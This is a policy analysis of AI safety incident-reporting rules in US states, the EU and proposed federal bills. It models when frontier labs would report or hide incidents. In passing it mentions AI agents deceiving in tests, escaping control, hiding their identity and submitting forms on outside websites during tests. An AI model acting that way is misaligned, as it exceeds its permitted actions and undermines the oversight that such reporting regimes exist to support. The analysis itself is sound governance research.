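State penalties are too small to change what a large lab does. A lab with yearly sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. In the base case, reporting an incident loses the lab $5 million through lawsuits and lost customers. A $1 million state penalty with a 30% chance of detection adds only $300,000 to the expected loss from staying silent.

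The penalties may not favour reporting. New York and Illinois also penalise a large lab for breaking its own safety framework, the document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. Suppose each penalty is 1 unit and a report has a 50% chance of showing that the lab broke its framework. Reporting then has an expected cost of 0.5. A lab that stays silent has a 30% chance of paying 1 for the missing report and facing the same 50% chance of paying another 1, for an expected cost of 0.45. If officials treat the second violation as a repeat and charge 3 for it, the expected cost of silence rises to 0.75. Either way, the amounts are so small that the lab will decide on other grounds, such as its reputation or its relations with Washington.

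None of the three state laws penalizes a lab simply because an incident happened, so a lab that followed its framework and reported on time would owe no penalty. The Attorney General also has to win a civil action to collect a penalty. In that respect, these laws are far more predictable than the White House task force's warning to labs in October.

Labs have less reassurance in Illinois because they must send each report to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue them under the law. In New York, reports go to a separate office, which must consider passing them on to the state's Attorney General. No state limits how officials may use the information in these reports.

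California officials can also send a report to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the state's reporting section. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but not the risk that the recipient will use the report against the lab. If Anthropic told California about an incident, the Pentagon could end up reading the report. Limits on use that applied to every agency receiving the report would prevent the Pentagon from using it against Anthropic.

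Reports that labs volunteer may get less protection than reports the law requires. California's exemption from public-records law covers "a report of a critical safety incident". If a lab reported a near miss that didn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident, a journalist could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. Illinois uses similar wording. Both states could fix this by protecting anything a lab submits in good faith through the reporting portal.

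The FRONTIER Act's penalties are large enough to matter, but they could discourage a lab that has hidden an incident from reporting it later. Suppose a lab considers reporting after 100 days of silence. Penalties began accruing after the third day, so reporting now exposes it to as much as 97 days of penalties. If it waits another 100 days with a 0.3 chance of discovery, its expected penalty is at most 0.3 × 197, or about 59 days' worth. The lab therefore stays silent, even though a new chief executive or a change of heart might otherwise have led it to report. The bill could avoid this by capping the total penalty for labs that report an incident before anyone else reveals it.

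The same bill sets unusually clear limits on emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. Renewing either would require a new finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could seek a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

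Those limits would have done little to protect Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, because the department relied on a different legal ground, calling the company a supply-chain risk. An official who wanted to punish a lab could still use procurement law and avoid the hearing, the written conditions and the expiry date. To prevent this, the bill would have to stop agencies from basing any adverse decision on an incident report unless they had independent evidence.

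### Three invented incidents

Three examples show how the rules work together. In the first, a contractor copies the weights of a lab's best model onto a private drive, but nobody has used the copy. In the second, an agent under test submits a form on a real company's website, wasting a few hours of the company's time. In the third, a lab finds that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen.

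| Rule | Copied weights | Form on an outside website | New dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | No report due | No report due | No incident report; a quarterly summary if the lab has assessed a catastrophic risk from internal use |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, within 5 days for labs that signed the code | Probably not | No incident report; a risk report before release |
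| FRONTIER Act | Yes, within 72 hours | Only if it counts as loss of control | No incident report; a quarterly summary of risks from internal use |
| Moran's bill | Yes, within 7 days | Depends on the Commerce Department's thresholds | Yes, within 7 days |

In the copied-weights case, a silent lab has a 0.05 chance of being discovered, and exposure would do it 100 units of harm through blame and lost business. The expected harm from silence is therefore 5, the same as the harm from the lawsuits and lost customers that would follow a report. The state laws do not require the lab to report this incident, so any fear of a sanction after reporting is enough to keep it quiet.

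Under the FRONTIER Act, if the theft came out after 200 days, the lab could owe up to another 197, which raises the expected loss from silence to about 15. The lab would report if it expected a sanction below 10 for reporting. In Europe, a lab with $20 billion in sales could face a fine of up to 600. Its expected loss from silence could then be 35, and it would report even if it expected a sanction of nearly 30. These figures use the maximum fines, and a lab that expected lenient enforcement would find silence more attractive.

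When the incident is a form submitted on an outside website, the company that received it has its own records, so the chance of discovery is 0.3 and the expected loss from staying silent is 30. The lab is better off reporting if it expects a sanction below 25. Today it has to guess the sanction, because no American rule requires a report or specifies what would happen after one. The lab might reasonably apologise to the company and tell nobody else.

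Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab would also have to guess whether officials would consider the event a loss of control, but this uncertainty would push it towards reporting. If it saw an even chance that they would, and the event was discovered after 200 days, the expected cost of not reporting would be 60. The uncertainty would also lead to many trivial reports.

A lab has the most to fear from officials when its model shows a new dangerous capability, because they may restrict the model. Suppose the model would earn 5 a day, and the lab sees a 10% chance that a report leads to a 45-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act. That risk adds 22.5 to the expected cost of reporting, bringing it to 27.5. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected cost of staying silent is only about 6, even if discovery would carry the same risk of suspension.

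The bill partly addresses this problem for the largest companies. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to their records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. If this raised the chance of discovery to 0.5, the lab's expected loss from staying silent would be about 61, and it would do better to report.

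Quarterly summaries also help. California already requires them from large developers, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* provides a confidential portal for them. But they cover risks from a lab's internal use of its models, so a summary might omit a model's ability to help a stranger make a pathogen, which may pose little risk while only the lab's engineers can use the model. The lab would have to summarise its risk assessments when it released the model. If it never released the model, the state might never learn of the capability, even though a thief could later steal the weights.

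All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A lab could therefore be fined for announcing that its model was safe, even though keeping quiet about the pathogen result would often be legal.

### Has disclosing a capability led to restrictions?

There is very little public evidence on whether governments impose restrictions after labs disclose capabilities, which makes fear of restriction hard to assess. Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* says that Moran's bill followed "recent Commerce action against certain Anthropic models", but it doesn't describe the action or link it to anything Anthropic had disclosed. Even when a restriction follows a disclosure, the disclosure may not have caused it, for instance if officials had already tested the model themselves.

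The Pentagon punished Anthropic over contract terms, not for its warnings about Mythos, so that case doesn't settle whether officials would punish a lab for reporting a capability. A lab that feared restrictions for reporting one would be basing that fear on what officials could do and on how they treated Anthropic in a different dispute.

Labs also keep capabilities secret for commercial reasons. A detailed report may show a rival which training methods work, or reveal a product before its launch. Officials could mistake this commercial motive for fear of punishment and offer leniency that would not lead labs to disclose more. A lab that fears punishment may also say it is protecting trade secrets, because that reason sounds more acceptable.

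Whom a lab tells can help show whether it withholds information to protect commercial secrets or to avoid punishment. If a lab shared a finding with its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum but withheld it from the government, commercial secrecy would be a weak explanation, and the lab would need limits on what officials could do with the information before it said more. If it told a government testing body but kept the details from its rivals, secrecy would be a good explanation, and stronger confidentiality would persuade it to say more.

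### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, makes seven recommendations for reporting laws.

| Recommendation | What current laws do | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Include near misses | State laws leave most of them out | Worth doing with strong protection and light penalties |
| Include training, testing and internal use | State laws cover internal use but exclude deception in tests designed to provoke it | Essential, since the 2026 cases arose in tests or internal use |
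| Investigate serious incidents independently | The EU doesn't require it; Illinois requires yearly audits of compliance | Useful, but investigators need limits on how others use their findings |
| Trace agents to their operators | No requirement in the state laws | Helps victims most, though an escaped agent may hide its identity |
| Say which data labs must keep | State laws cover redacted documents, not agents' logs | Essential, because every other check depends on it |
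| Pilot a safe harbour | None | Promising, but hard to evaluate |
| Require plans to fix failures, and share lessons | States will publish yearly anonymous summaries | Should apply even when a lab gets leniency |

The recommendations work well together because broader triggers and better records make concealment riskier, while the safe harbour gives labs less to fear from reporting. A government that adopted only the first five would learn more from inspections and victims, but it would also give labs new reasons to fear what their own reports might reveal.

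A pilot is a sensible way to start because nobody has tried a safe harbour for frontier AI. Reports made during the pilot would need permanent protection, as they would under any scheme with an end date. Starting with near misses and copied weights that nobody has used would also make sense, because these incidents have no victims to compensate.

Officials would then need a better way to judge the pilot than counting reports. Wei and Heim give an example from aviation, where a 2015 study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reaching the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. The reports came from the main system and at least ten others, and some of them described the same collisions.

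AI regulators could use overlapping sources in a similar way. Suppose outside researchers, victims and testers find 20 incidents in the year before the pilot, and labs had already reported 12 of them, a reporting rate of 60%. If outsiders find another 20 the next year and labs had already reported 16, the rate has risen to 80%, however many incidents there were in total. Numbers this small could change by chance, and the method can't measure incidents that outsiders never find, but it would still be much better evidence than the labs' own totals.

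Yearly public summaries could show the results of these rules, but California only has to publish its first from January 2027, New York from January 2028 and Illinois by January 2029. The early summaries may include almost no incidents because so few are reportable.

### Learning or accountability

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They break the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which type of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come to be reportable, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made.

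Wei and Heim put a reporting system's goal first because it affects the rest of its design. A system can help people learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them, and they find that few systems do both. Voluntary, confidential reports to a body that can't punish anyone are better suited to learning, while compulsory reports that a regulator can act on are better suited to accountability. They suggest building several systems with one goal each, as in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

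By this standard, the state laws are inconsistent. They provide for anonymous summaries so that everyone can learn, but they don't protect labs from officials who might use the reports to hold them accountable. In Illinois, the same official, the Attorney General, both reads the reports and brings the cases.

One alternative to separate systems is Denmark's aviation law, which makes reporting compulsory but keeps the reports from prosecutors. The reports can then support learning while officials pursue accountability using other evidence. This may suit AI better than a collection of voluntary programmes, because there are only a few frontier labs and one missing report could matter a great deal.

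Wei and Heim's argument for collecting reports from many groups applies more directly. They describe an emergency-room study in which staff reported most new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers identified others. In AI, the equivalent groups would include engineers, customers, testing firms and the owners of websites that agents visit. California, New York and Illinois all let the public report critical safety incidents. The narrow definition of such incidents limits the value of public reporting, since a strange form sent to a website would not qualify.

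Their framework deliberately excludes whistleblowing and security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. It therefore offers little guidance on the theft of model weights, which few outsiders would notice. It also only matches a design to a goal, so it doesn't help a government choose which goal to pursue.

### What labs promise

Labs can also set reporting deadlines without a law. *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (The Business Index, 2026) reports that OpenAI pledged in September to disclose AI safety incidents within six to twelve days, and calls this the first deadline of its kind from any lab. Twelve days is shorter than California's limit, and the pledge isn't restricted to incidents that injure someone. Under the pledge, the deadline for disclosing the Medicare incident would have been 24 August, 17 days before OpenAI's email.

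A promise to disclose every incident within twelve days is worth little when the lab that sets the deadline also decides what counts as an incident. Less than a week after news of the pledge, OpenAI cited its own thresholds to explain its late notice to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

Existing law could help enforce such promises. Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their AI systems. A lab that publicly promised prompt disclosure and then hid an incident would be an obvious target. The commission's chairman also helps lead the White House task force, so a lab out of favour might worry that officials would enforce its pledge more strictly than a rival's.

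State laws are more predictable because they penalise a large developer that doesn't comply with its own safety framework. The framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a lab wrote a twelve-day deadline into it, missing the deadline could be a violation. A lab that wants people to believe its promise can therefore easily bind itself, but other labs have a reason to keep their frameworks vague and put their promises in blog posts.

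Pledges are most useful as evidence of what is practical. If OpenAI can disclose incidents within twelve days, other labs will find it harder to argue that they need longer. But labs keep pledges to protect their reputations, so pledges will do least to encourage disclosure of incidents that nobody outside the company is likely to discover.

### The case for binding standards

Some groups think governments rely too much on what labs choose to tell them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations argue that AI companies haven't been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They ask Congress for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life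 Institute.

The letter doesn't discuss leniency for labs that report, but its argument seriously challenges such a policy. The government receives reports only after failures have happened. A standard that required every test environment to be cut off from the internet might have prevented several of the 2026 intrusions, and an auditor could check compliance without waiting for a lab to report a failure. Under a leniency policy, the public would also have to trust companies that have just failed and accept that some of them won't be punished.

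Clear standards can also make punishment more predictable. A lab required to isolate its tests can tell whether it has broken the rule. By contrast, Merken and Scarcella describe a Senate proposal that would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that labs are taking precautions under a general "duty of care". A lab couldn't know in advance how much care was enough, the same uncertainty that leads some companies to take too many precautions and others too few.

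Even good standards can discourage reports if officials learn about violations from the reports. Suppose breaking a standard carries a fine of 50, and auditors have a 0.2 chance of finding the violation by themselves. If reporting the resulting incident doesn't change the chance of a fine, the lab expects to lose 10 whether or not it reports. But if a report raises that chance to 0.8, reporting adds 30 to the lab's expected loss, enough to stop it from reporting in the base case. Requiring officials to prove the violation from an audit or other independent evidence would return the chance to 0.2 and remove the added loss.

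Audits would therefore have to catch most violations, and the audits in current law may not be strong enough. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, in which an auditor will check whether the lab complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements. Because the lab writes its own framework, a lab with a weak one could pass every audit and still have the kind of incident that the letter's signatories want Congress to prevent.
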